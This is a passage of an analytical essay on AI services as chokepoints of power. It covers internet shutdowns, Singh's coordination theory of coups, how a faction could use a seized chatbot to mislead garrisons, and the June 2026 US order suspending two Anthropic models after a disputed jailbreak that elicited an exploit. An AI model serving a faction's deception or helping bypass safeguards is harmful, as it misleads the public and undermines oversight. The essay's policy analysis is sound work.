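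In the preliminary paper *Disconnecting Dissent*, Schiller (2024) tries to estimate how shutdowns in India affect riots by using differences in mobile phone coverage. When officials shut down a district, some of its subdistricts accidentally keep a signal from long-range towers across the boundary. Schiller uses these as a control group for neighboring subdistricts that lost service, since both groups faced the same order and usually the same unrest. He then compares how the number of riots changed in each group between the week before the shutdown and the week after. If riots rose by five in the subdistricts that lost service and by two in those that kept it, the estimated effect would be three additional riots.

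Schiller concludes that shutdowns increase riots. The design is much better than a before-and-after comparison, but it has limits. The analysis compares 128 subdistricts that lost service with 102 that kept it, and only 214 of the roughly 500 shutdowns had protests or riots in both groups. It leaves out Jammu and Kashmir, where shutdowns have been longest. The subdistricts that kept a signal averaged about 636,000 people, against 465,000 in those that lost it, so the two groups may not be perfectly matched. The results cover one week, whereas Iran's blackout lasted three months.

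*A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (Ruohonen, 2021) compared countries and found the opposite, that those with more shutdowns and more government monitoring of social media tended to have fewer protests. But a government that does these things probably also arrests organisers, which would reduce protests with or without a shutdown. Schiller also measured riots separately, and a shutdown could reduce large organised marches while making smaller gatherings more violent. On balance, the evidence gives a government little reason to expect a shutdown to reduce unrest, though it does not show that a shutdown always makes unrest worse.

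A government may have aims other than reducing unrest. Miner found that the pattern of shutdowns in India is consistent with the targeting of political opponents. Human rights activists believe that Iran's authorities used the blackouts partly to hide a crackdown. A shutdown could serve that purpose even if it increased unrest. Shutdowns can also fail completely. *Digital Barricades and Blackouts* (Madapathi, 2024) recounts that Indian officials repeatedly cut the internet during the farmers' protests of 2020–21, but the farmers still won the repeal of all three laws they opposed.

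### How far the comparison with AI services goes

The most obvious similarity between these networks and AI services is that a small number of operators run them. To cut communications, Mubarak needed control of a few providers, the RSF needed control of three companies' data centres, and Iran needed control of one gateway. A handful of developers and cloud companies run the most widely used AI services, so a government with authority over them could cut off those services in a similar way. Most governments have no such authority, because the companies are abroad. They would have to cut the country's international internet connection, as Iran did, which would also block much else that depends on it. Even then, they could not stop a model running on machines inside the country, or one that people had already downloaded.

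Governments would probably have cut communications more often if their countries did not depend on them. Poland's shutdown left citizens without ambulances, and Iran's government lost businesses that paid taxes. In 2022 Iran had limited its cuts to mobile networks at night, partly to reduce this kind of damage. A faction that controlled an AI service would have less reason to hold back, because the operator already checks every customer's credentials. The faction could keep the service running for its own ministries and soldiers and cut off everyone else. Iran built something similar for the whole internet, with in-person identity checks for some business users, but an AI company has the necessary controls from the start.

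AI users could recover from a shutdown faster than Sudan's operators did. Sudani needed ten days and a new data centre to restore service, but a person who loses ChatGPT can open Gemini within a minute. A faction would therefore have to stop several services at once to cut people off from AI. Restoring the original service could still take longer than ten days if its operator had lost the machines and had to find spare chips.

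The public can also tell from a blackout that something serious has happened, whether or not the government admits it. People in Warsaw knew when they woke to dead telephones and tanks in the street. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Access Now's report for 2025, found that authorities outside India acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests and political instability. A government could more easily pass off the loss of one AI service as a technical fault, since such faults are common. Far fewer people would believe that explanation if every major service failed during a disputed election.

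An AI shutdown differs from a communications shutdown in the most important respect, because people who lose an AI service can still call one another, read the news, complain, and arrange to meet. They have no need to go into the street to find out what is happening. Two of Hassanpour's three explanations for what happened in Egypt, the need to talk in person and the loss of central coordination, would hardly apply. The third might, because a shutdown could still anger people who had ignored politics until their work stopped. Because people could still communicate, Schiller's results on riots are also poor evidence about what an AI shutdown would do.

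Turkey's restrictions in March 2025 are a closer match. After police arrested Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, the government limited access to apps including WhatsApp, TikTok and X but left the rest of the internet running, according to CERL's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*. But the government was still targeting apps that connect people with one another. Iran's allowlist suggests that a government may see AI differently. It let people use ChatGPT while still blocking Instagram and Telegram, perhaps because a chatbot is useful to businesses and does not help a crowd gather.

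## Why coup leaders seized broadcasting, and whether AI services play the same role

Coup leaders have usually wanted to be heard, and a communications blackout would silence them along with everyone else. In the twentieth century they often sent soldiers to the main radio station in the first hours, although holding it gave them no extra weapons or troops. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, explains why. Its explanation suggests what a faction might want from an AI service and where the comparison with broadcasting fails.

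### Singh's argument

Earlier writers mostly treated coups as either battles, won by the side with more force and better tactics, or elections, won by the side that most officers agree with. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, associates the battle view with Edward Luttwak, whose handbook *Coup d'État* first appeared in 1968. Singh argues instead that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do.

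Singh's argument starts with the officers who had no part in the plot. In *Why Turkey's coup failed, according to an expert* (2016), an interview about that July's attempt, he describes a small group trying to seize power, perhaps a few diehard loyalists, and most of the military uncommitted between them. The uncommitted officers want to end up on the winning side. According to Orbach, most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their politics had little to do with their choice, and that they had thought about their own interests and the safety of their soldiers. Both sides also hope to govern the country afterwards, which gives them a reason to avoid a civil war.

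Which side wins depends largely on people who are still undecided, so each of them has to guess what the others will do. Anyone who can shape those guesses can bring about the result. Singh calls this "making a fact". Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book, both titled *Seizing Power*, describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. A national broadcast suits this purpose because every garrison hears it at once. Singh advises the speaker to announce that the coup has succeeded and that everyone important supports it, rather than list grievances. This announcement may be false when it is made but become true later that day.

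Singh compiled a list of all the coup attempts he could identify from 1950 to 2000. According to Lawfare, at least one attempt took place in 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 76% in North Africa and the Middle East, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia. He also studied the Soviet coup of 1991 and, according to Good Authority, spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven attempts in Ghana. He found that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, and that a country's past coups help to predict how the next one will end. He thinks this is because people take a general's claim of victory more seriously and expect a coup to succeed where others have.

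These statistics support the theory only indirectly, since neither rank nor past outcomes measures the effect of a broadcast. Sutton points out that a general may simply command more force. Orbach objects that the period Singh chose over-represents Africa and Latin America, and that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. One of the seven, a 1967 coup attempt, also fits the theory badly. The plotters controlled the messages and confused senior officers, but the coup collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* argues that loyalty mattered more than messaging there.

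### When joining a coup pays

A short calculation, with invented values in brackets, shows how a broadcast could decide a coup's outcome. An officer has two choices, and the coup can end in two ways.

| | The coup wins | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | He gains *b* (1) | He loses *c* (4) |
| He stays loyal | He loses *d* (1) | Nothing changes (0) |

The largest value is *c* because an officer who joins a failed coup may face a firing squad, while a loyal officer on the losing side may only lose his post. If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, joining is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average and staying loyal is worth −*pd*. Joining is better when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c* + *d*), which is 4/6, or about 0.67.

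An officer who puts the coup's chance of success at 0.5 expects to lose 1.5 by joining and 0.5 by staying loyal, so he stays loyal. At 0.7, he expects to lose 0.5 by joining and 0.7 by staying loyal, so he joins. If every officer has the same stakes, a broadcast that raises their shared estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 leads them all to join, even if the plotters' forces haven't grown. Real officers have different stakes, so the same broadcast would move only those whose threshold for joining lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

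*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses a similar calculation, without the penalty for staying loyal. It adds the government's strength, measured as the share of potential participants who must join for the coup to succeed. Some governments are so weak that they would fall even if nobody joined, and others could survive even if everyone did. Between these extremes, expectations can decide the result. A coup that needs 40% of officers succeeds if they all expect the others to join and fails if they all expect the others to stay in barracks.

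### Why public knowledge differs from private belief

Suppose the plotters have no television station, so they telephone each officer and persuade him that the coup has a 0.7 chance of success. An officer does not know who else was called. If he thinks his colleagues still put the chance at 0.5, he expects them to stay loyal. The coup cannot succeed without them, so he lowers his own estimate and stays loyal too. All the officers may therefore stay loyal even though each was persuaded by his call.

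A broadcast removes this difficulty. The colonel sees the announcement, knows that his colleagues have seen it and knows that they know he has. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Singh's argument draws on the political scientist Michael Chwe's work on it.

Baker and colleagues' model illustrates how much difference a public announcement could make. Each officer has his own very accurate estimate of how many people the coup needs, but the estimates differ slightly. An officer whose estimate leaves him undecided cannot tell whether his colleagues' estimates are slightly more or less encouraging than his own, so to him every turnout from nobody to everybody is equally likely. A coup that needs a third of the officers therefore seems to him to have a two-thirds chance of success, which is the chance at which an officer in the example is undecided once the penalty for loyalty is included.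 With those stakes and only private information, a coup succeeds if it needs a third of the officers or fewer. With a public announcement that everyone believed, a coup could succeed even if it needed nearly all of them.

That result depends on officers reasoning very carefully about one another. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments have found only limited support for such models' predictions. Their data cover 839 cases from 1950 to 2021 in which a country had at least one coup attempt in a given year. Coups succeeded in 376 of those cases, but the data do not record who controlled the radio.

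### Capozza's model

Plotters choose when to strike, which complicates any comparison of successful and failed coups. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. We can therefore infer from the success rate, which is close to one-half, how much risk plotters will accept, but little about the governments they attack. If he is right, Singh's finding about rank is harder to interpret. Generals and captains may have different success rates partly because they wait for different odds.

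Like Singh, Capozza treats a coup as a coordination problem among elites, but he puts more weight on position and punishment. In his model, influence over the outcome comes from arms, command and proximity, and larger numbers add nothing. The winners purge the losers, so the undecided hurry to join the likely winner instead of letting others take the risk. A reputation for savagery helps the plotters until officers fear a junta too much to join it.

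The worked example can show both effects. If the plotters are likely to shoot loyal officers, raising *d* from 1 to 4, the threshold falls to 0.44, and an officer who puts the chance at 0.5 joins without hearing any broadcast. If officers also expect the junta to turn on its own supporters, so that the payoff for joining the winner is −3 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.8, higher than at the start.

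In Singh's account, a broadcast raises an officer's estimate of the coup's chance of success, while in Capozza's, a purge changes what the officer stands to gain or lose. The two accounts are compatible, but Singh's suggests that a government should defend itself by trying to stay on the air, and Capozza's that it should be careful about whom it punishes. Capozza finds that terror protects a regime when it is selective but topples it when it is indiscriminate.

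### Petrograd, Spain and Moscow

Petrograd in 1917 had telegraph and telephone systems but no broadcasting in the modern sense. On 24 and 25 October, by the calendar Russia then used, forces under a Bolshevik-led committee occupied the telegraph office, the telephone exchange, the State Bank and several railway stations. On the morning of the 25th, Lenin issued a proclamation that the Provisional Government had fallen, an example of what Singh later called "making a fact". The government's ministers were still in the Winter Palace, and Lenin's forces did not arrest them until early the next day.

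In *Technique du coup d'état* (1931), the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte claimed that Leon Trotsky, who organised the seizure, won because a small trained force captured the city's technical services, and that such a force could overthrow any modern state whatever its politics. Trotsky ridiculed the book. A stronger reason to doubt the claim is that much of the Petrograd garrison had accepted the committee's authority several days earlier, and few of the remaining troops were willing to fight for the government. The exchanges and stations were useful to people who already had most of the soldiers on their side or out of the way. Anyone who argues that control of the data centres would bring control of the state also needs to explain how the people who seize them would win over the army or keep it from intervening.

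In Spain, the government's side made the decisive broadcast. On 23 February 1981, armed Civil Guards stormed parliament and took the deputies hostage, while a general in Valencia sent tanks into the streets. In the early hours of 24 February, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform and condemned the coup. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that this broadcast defeated it. That may overstate the broadcast's effect, because the king had spent the evening telephoning regional commanders, and most had not joined the plotters by the time he appeared. But none of the commanders could be sure what he had told the others until they heard him say it in public.

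The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed, although Singh's finding about rank would predict success. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They confined the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday house and had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who opposed them from the parliament building in Moscow. In Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, Yeltsin's circle spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and cancelled an attack on the parliament.

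Other writers explain the failure differently. Defence-in-Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016) notes that the plotters lacked the air force's transport planes, so they could not move troops around a country with ten time zones. Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, credit the partly free media, which allowed protests to begin the same evening. They contrast this with 1964, when the Soviet public learned of Nikita Khrushchev's removal only after it was complete. The shortage of aircraft does not explain why the plotters cancelled an attack in a city where they already had troops, but the protests might. If so, that counts against Singh's finding that civilians rarely affect the outcome unless they can influence officers.

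Boleslavsky and colleagues use a model to argue that a dictator may benefit from a somewhat free press. Such a press makes a popular revolt more likely, but it also lets people learn that he is worth defending if members of his regime try to remove him. Turkey's president survived the 2016 coup attempt with the help of a private television channel.

### Turkey

The plotters in Turkey did much of what Singh recommends. The attempt became public at about 10 p.m. on Friday 15 July 2016, according to Esen and Gumuscu (2017). Soldiers occupied the state broadcaster, TRT, and made a newsreader announce that the armed forces had taken power. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whom they had failed to capture, then spoke by video call on CNN Türk, a private channel, and supporters filled the streets. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup. It had failed by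 morning, and the prime minister said 265 people had died.

Orbach concludes that a single broadcast can no longer make a coup look settled in a country with many channels, and that Singh should reconsider the importance of crowds. Luttwak (2016) made a similar point in a preface to the revised edition of *Coup d'État*, written before the attempt. He thought plotters could no longer gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even a very small country might have a dozen stations and social media had made all broadcasting less important.

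A week after the coup, Singh told On the Media that plotters need to shut down the stations they are not using, and that these plotters closed CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had spoken. In his view, they also chose the wrong speaker. A general who shows his face on television risks his life, which suggests that he expects to win, but these plotters stayed off screen and had a newsreader read an anonymous statement. Singh was less certain than Luttwak about social media. He thought Twitter spread information quickly but "privately", so its users could not be sure what everyone else had seen.

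His explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because whenever plotters hold a station and lose, one can blame their message. According to The Strategy Bridge, Singh makes a similar argument about the failed coup by Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, which had wide support but, in Singh's view, a garbled message. The theory would be more convincing if someone rated the broadcasts' quality without knowing how the coups had ended.

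Some explanations for the failure of Turkey's coup have little to do with broadcasting. Luttwak (2016), in *Why Turkey's Coup d'État Failed*, blames the plotters for failing to seize the head of government first and for leaving loyal tanks, helicopters and jets able to intervene. Chance may also have mattered, as DW's *Coup failure* suggests that the night might have ended very differently if the helicopter team sent to find Erdoğan had arrived a few minutes earlier. Esen and Gumuscu argue in *Turkey* that the ruling party could mobilise people partly because it already controlled much of the conventional and social media. If so, the plotters needed to do more than silence one channel, because they were competing with an established network of outlets.

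The evidence about Turkey's 2016 coup attempt is also incomplete. RUSI, a British defence think tank, warned soon afterwards that full and accurate details were unlikely to emerge, because the government's survival depended on its own version of events. Writers in Small Wars Journal were still disputing in 2025 whether the coup was genuine or a pretext for Erdoğan to gather more power. One writer replied that both could be true, and that forecasters had ranked Turkey the 11th most likely country to have a failed coup in 2016.

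Erdoğan's call worked partly because it showed that he was alive, free and still in the country. Something similar happened in Germany on 20 July 1944, after a bomb failed to kill Hitler. The conspirators assured officers that the whole army had joined them, but they did not capture the radio stations, and supporters began to desert once Joseph Goebbels announced that Hitler had survived. Orbach, a historian of the plot, thinks that even control of the radio might not have saved it, because soldiers would not follow the conspirators while Hitler lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, some senior officers favoured a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to put it down. A broadcast is much less likely to change whom people will obey than what they think is happening.

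### What an AI service could do during a coup

No coup is known to have depended on an AI service, so the comparison with broadcasting is based on what these services have done in ordinary times and on guesses about how people would use them in a crisis.

The most direct parallel would be a chatbot that tells millions of people who is in charge. ChatGPT has a far larger audience than most national broadcasters, and OpenAI can change its standing instructions overnight. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began raising a disputed claim about South African politics in unrelated conversations, and its maker, xAI, said that someone had altered its instructions without authorisation. China's exam restrictions showed that several companies can block a subject during the same few hours. But nobody has shown that officers would consult a chatbot during a coup, or believe what it told them.

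A seized chatbot would probably be a poor substitute for a broadcast. A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training, so an answer about a coup in progress would have to come from a web search or from instructions the operator added. A faction that controlled the newsrooms might therefore get chatbots to repeat its claims without seizing an AI company. If it controlled a chatbot but not the newsrooms, the chatbot's answers would contradict almost everything else users could find.

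A chatbot also answers people one at a time, so a user, like the colonel who takes a telephone call, does not know what anyone else has heard. Singh's remark about Twitter applies even more strongly to chatbots, because other people can at least see a post. To create common knowledge, an operator would need something like a notice on every user's home screen, and people would need to know that everyone had received it. Such a notice would still be anonymous and made at no risk to anyone, which was one of the problems with the broadcast in Turkey.

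An AI service would give a faction one advantage over broadcasting, because its private answers can differ. A broadcast gives every garrison the same message, but a faction could use an AI service to tell each garrison that its neighbours had already joined. This would work best if commanders could not talk to each other and discover the lie, but a network blackout that prevented them from talking might also cut them off from the service. Officers are the audience that matters most in Singh's theory, but they also have radios and colleagues, so they are probably the audience least dependent on a chatbot for news.

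An AI service could also help either side plan. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 shows that an AI agent can carry out parts of a covert operation, though breaking into computer networks is very different from persuading a brigade commander to join a coup. Luttwak explains that a coup requires long discussions beforehand about who will do what and who will get which job, and that rulers maintain rival spy services to overhear them. Plotters who discussed their plan with a hosted model would risk its operator finding out too. They could avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own machine. The government has less need to hide its preparations and usually has better information about its own forces, so it is unclear which side would gain more.

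The third possibility is that AI does work that officials refuse to do. Singh's fence-sitters have influence because a coup cannot succeed without enough of them. In the earlier example, officers with only private information would carry out a coup that needed 30% of them, but not one that needed 40%. If AI could replace the other 10% of officers, the plotters would not need a broadcast. This could matter more than anything a chatbot told the public, but it is the most speculative of the three possibilities. If arms, command and proximity decide a coup, as in Capozza's model, a service that writes letters and processes payments would do little on the night, though it might help the winners govern the next morning if civil servants stayed at home.

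### Many services or one broadcaster

When Ghana's plotters took the main radio station, most people had no quick way to hear the other side, but someone who doubts ChatGPT today can ask Gemini or Claude, or read a newspaper. Luttwak's argument about radio stations applies to AI services too, since a faction that captured one service would leave competing services running. Just one of those giving a different answer could do what CNN Türk did. Users might see that answer without looking for it, because people post screenshots of strange answers. Orbach expects that in future coups neither side will be able to silence the other, so the side with more allies in the media and more skill in making its opponent's news look false will win. He thinks the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow already worked this way.

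But having many outlets does not guarantee that people receive independent information. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) models a government that tries to look stronger than it is. Each media outlet gives some weight to the truth and the rest to the government's message. If a government with a true strength of 0.3 claims 0.7, outlets that weigh the two equally report 0.5 on average. Each report also contains random errors. Consulting many outlets can average out these errors but not the exaggeration, because every outlet shares it.

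The citizens in the model know that the government exaggerates, but not by how much. When enough outlets repeat similar figures, people settle on similar estimates, and a small exaggeration can then keep many of them at home. Edmond finds that adding outlets helps the government in exactly the cases where making outlets more reliable would hurt it. A given percentage increase in reliability has twice the effect of the same percentage increase in the number of outlets.

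Edmond wrote about news media and treated the outlets as identical, but AI services differ from one another. His result still matters for AI services because they could share an exaggeration. They may search the same news sites, rent machines from the same cloud companies or answer to the same regulator. Three chatbots that each repeat a false report from the state news agency would be more convincing than one. Services under different governments, and open-weight models that can search foreign news, would be less likely to share errors. Comparing their answers could expose a false claim.

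The protection competition gives also depends on who is attempting the takeover. A group of colonels would have to deal with each company separately and get its staff to cooperate, while other officers were still deciding whether to join the coup. One captured chatbot would probably be much less useful to them than a national radio station was in 1967. A president who refuses to leave office, however, might need to send only one instruction to every company under his authority. In a country that hosts most of the main services, competition would do little to stop him unless some of the companies refused.

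## Shutdown by government order: the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, the company switched off both models for every customer. Chavez describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market. Nobody was attempting a coup, and Anthropic obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it. The case therefore shows how fast a letter can shut down a service when the company complies, but not what would happen if a company refused.

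### From the order to the models' return

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model underneath. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

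The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required Anthropic to get a government licence before letting any foreign national use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

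The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer's internet address may show that he is in Chicago, but not whether he is a Canadian on a business trip. Even a passport would not have settled the matter, because the rules do not treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. Commerce had ordered Anthropic to deny access only to certain users, but the result was a complete shutdown of both models. Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover, kept working.

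| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On sale to the public worldwide | Open to selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce allows access for approved American organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Back on Anthropic's own platforms | Access restored |

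The approved list on 26 June covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). When the controls ended, Anthropic said it would restore Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible, so the shutdown had also reached the copies sold through those clouds. The cloud companies probably cooperated, because they run some of those copies on servers that Anthropic cannot access.

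### How the letter worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on products with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS would normally make a new rule by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. It can skip that step by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export.

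Commerce has often sent such letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but it had never before sent one covering every foreign national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters often precede broader public restrictions.

The order could apply inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer in San Francisco who shows controlled designs to a French colleague may therefore need the same licence as if she had sent them to France.

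The letter had no end date and would stay in force until BIS sent another letter changing or cancelling it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they did not have to approve the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The shutdown therefore required only the Commerce Department and Anthropic to agree.

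### Whether using a model is an export

The order is lawful only if export law covers the models, letting a foreigner use them counts as an export, the provisions Lutnick cited allow a ban on every foreign national, and no exception applies. Lawyers have disputed each of these conditions.

Export law covers "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another product. Model weights fit this definition fairly well. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have controlled them, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. Lutnick's letter instead treated the models themselves as the controlled technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this a first and notes that the letter did not identify which products the models are needed for.

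*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers one possible answer, which is that a model's instructions for breaking into a computer might themselves be information needed to develop or use cyberattack software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models, not particular outputs. An output that nobody has requested does not exist yet, so Anthropic cannot have released it to anyone.

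The central dispute is whether remote use counts as an export. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets text back, but never receives the weights or the code. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

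Commerce could reply that access to a model can give away the model itself. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with reconstructing a program's human-readable source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. A skilled person can do this with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The comparison is weaker if distillation is easier than reconstructing source code, and Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have used distillation to extract its models' capabilities.

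In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have that power. A bill passed by one chamber is weak evidence of what existing law means. The advisory opinions are better evidence because they are the government's own reading of its rules. Commerce's position is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, but Rozenshtein points out that barring them might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

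Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will get hold of a product. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this concern some factual basis. But the section applies to a short list of countries, and the order also covered Canadians and Germans.

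The other provision, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and might justify a wider ban. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process the act requires for identifying such technology. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) contained twelve questions, with answers requested by 26 June. Kessler's later explanation of how "is informed" letters differ from licences does not answer the question about public notice.

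The export regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, which Harvard Law Review considers a plausible defence for Anthropic. Anthropic says Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, though none of them could download it. This is awkward for Commerce because if using Fable 5 counts as receiving it, the model was arguably widely available before the order, and if not, Anthropic's customers abroad had received no export. The argument does not help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

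Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes software for litigators, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The company is American but employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, it argued that the order went beyond what the export-control act allows, and it also raised the protection that American law gives to "informational materials". Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

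Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The challengers had the stronger arguments about remote access and the worldwide scope, but no judge ruled on either, so Commerce can still claim the same power. A suspension of less than three weeks may easily end before a court decides whether it was legal. An emergency injunction would be the main exception.

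### The disputed jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should prevent. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had found a method that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Both sides agree that a report of this kind reached the government before the order, but they disagree about how serious it was.

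David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. As Rozenshtein summarises it, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An unnamed official gave a similar account in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), and added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems.

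Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. It warned that withdrawing models over flaws this narrow would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Neither this statement nor the longer one on 30 June mentions an earlier request to withdraw Fable 5.

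Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. It reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tried could write the same exploit. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, which Lutnick could not have restricted with a letter to an American company. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

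When asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. He said another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments. But Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an immediate ban.

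Other explanations have less support. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. Hoefer also notes that a security researcher who saw the underlying work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak.

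Part of the disagreement is about whether a government should restrict any model with a dangerous capability, or only one that adds to what attackers could already do. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong defence if the model must add something, but it is irrelevant if having the capability is enough. Hoefer thinks there is a serious case for restricting any model with the capability, because nobody can take it back once it has spread. But a government applying that test consistently would also have restricted the other models that could do the same thing, and the US government reportedly had no plans to do so.

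That inconsistency led some observers to suspect that officials were singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk. The public evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the technique was narrow, but it does not show whether the company dismissed a reasonable request. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

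### Effects on defenders, allies and competitors

The shutdown cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to protect computer systems, while attackers who relied on other models were unaffected. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The order also covered foreign employees at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards, and Lutnick did not exempt them until his letter of 26 June.

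Governments allied to the United States lost access along with everyone else. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had directed American national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that Washington then made Anthropic cut off US allies, the kind of action the memorandum was meant to protect American forces from. Leaders at the G7 summit reportedly discussed a special channel to restore access for vetted allies and firms.

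Anthropic's competitors kept selling their existing models, but the government also influenced their next releases. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and called this a "short-term step". The request came while a competitor's models were switched off, so OpenAI had good reason to agree even though it had received no order.

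In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let a company obey a similar order without cutting off everyone, but they would also make selective denial easier. In June, Americans lost the models too, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. An order that affected only foreigners would have caused less trouble at home and might have lasted longer.

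### Why one letter was enough

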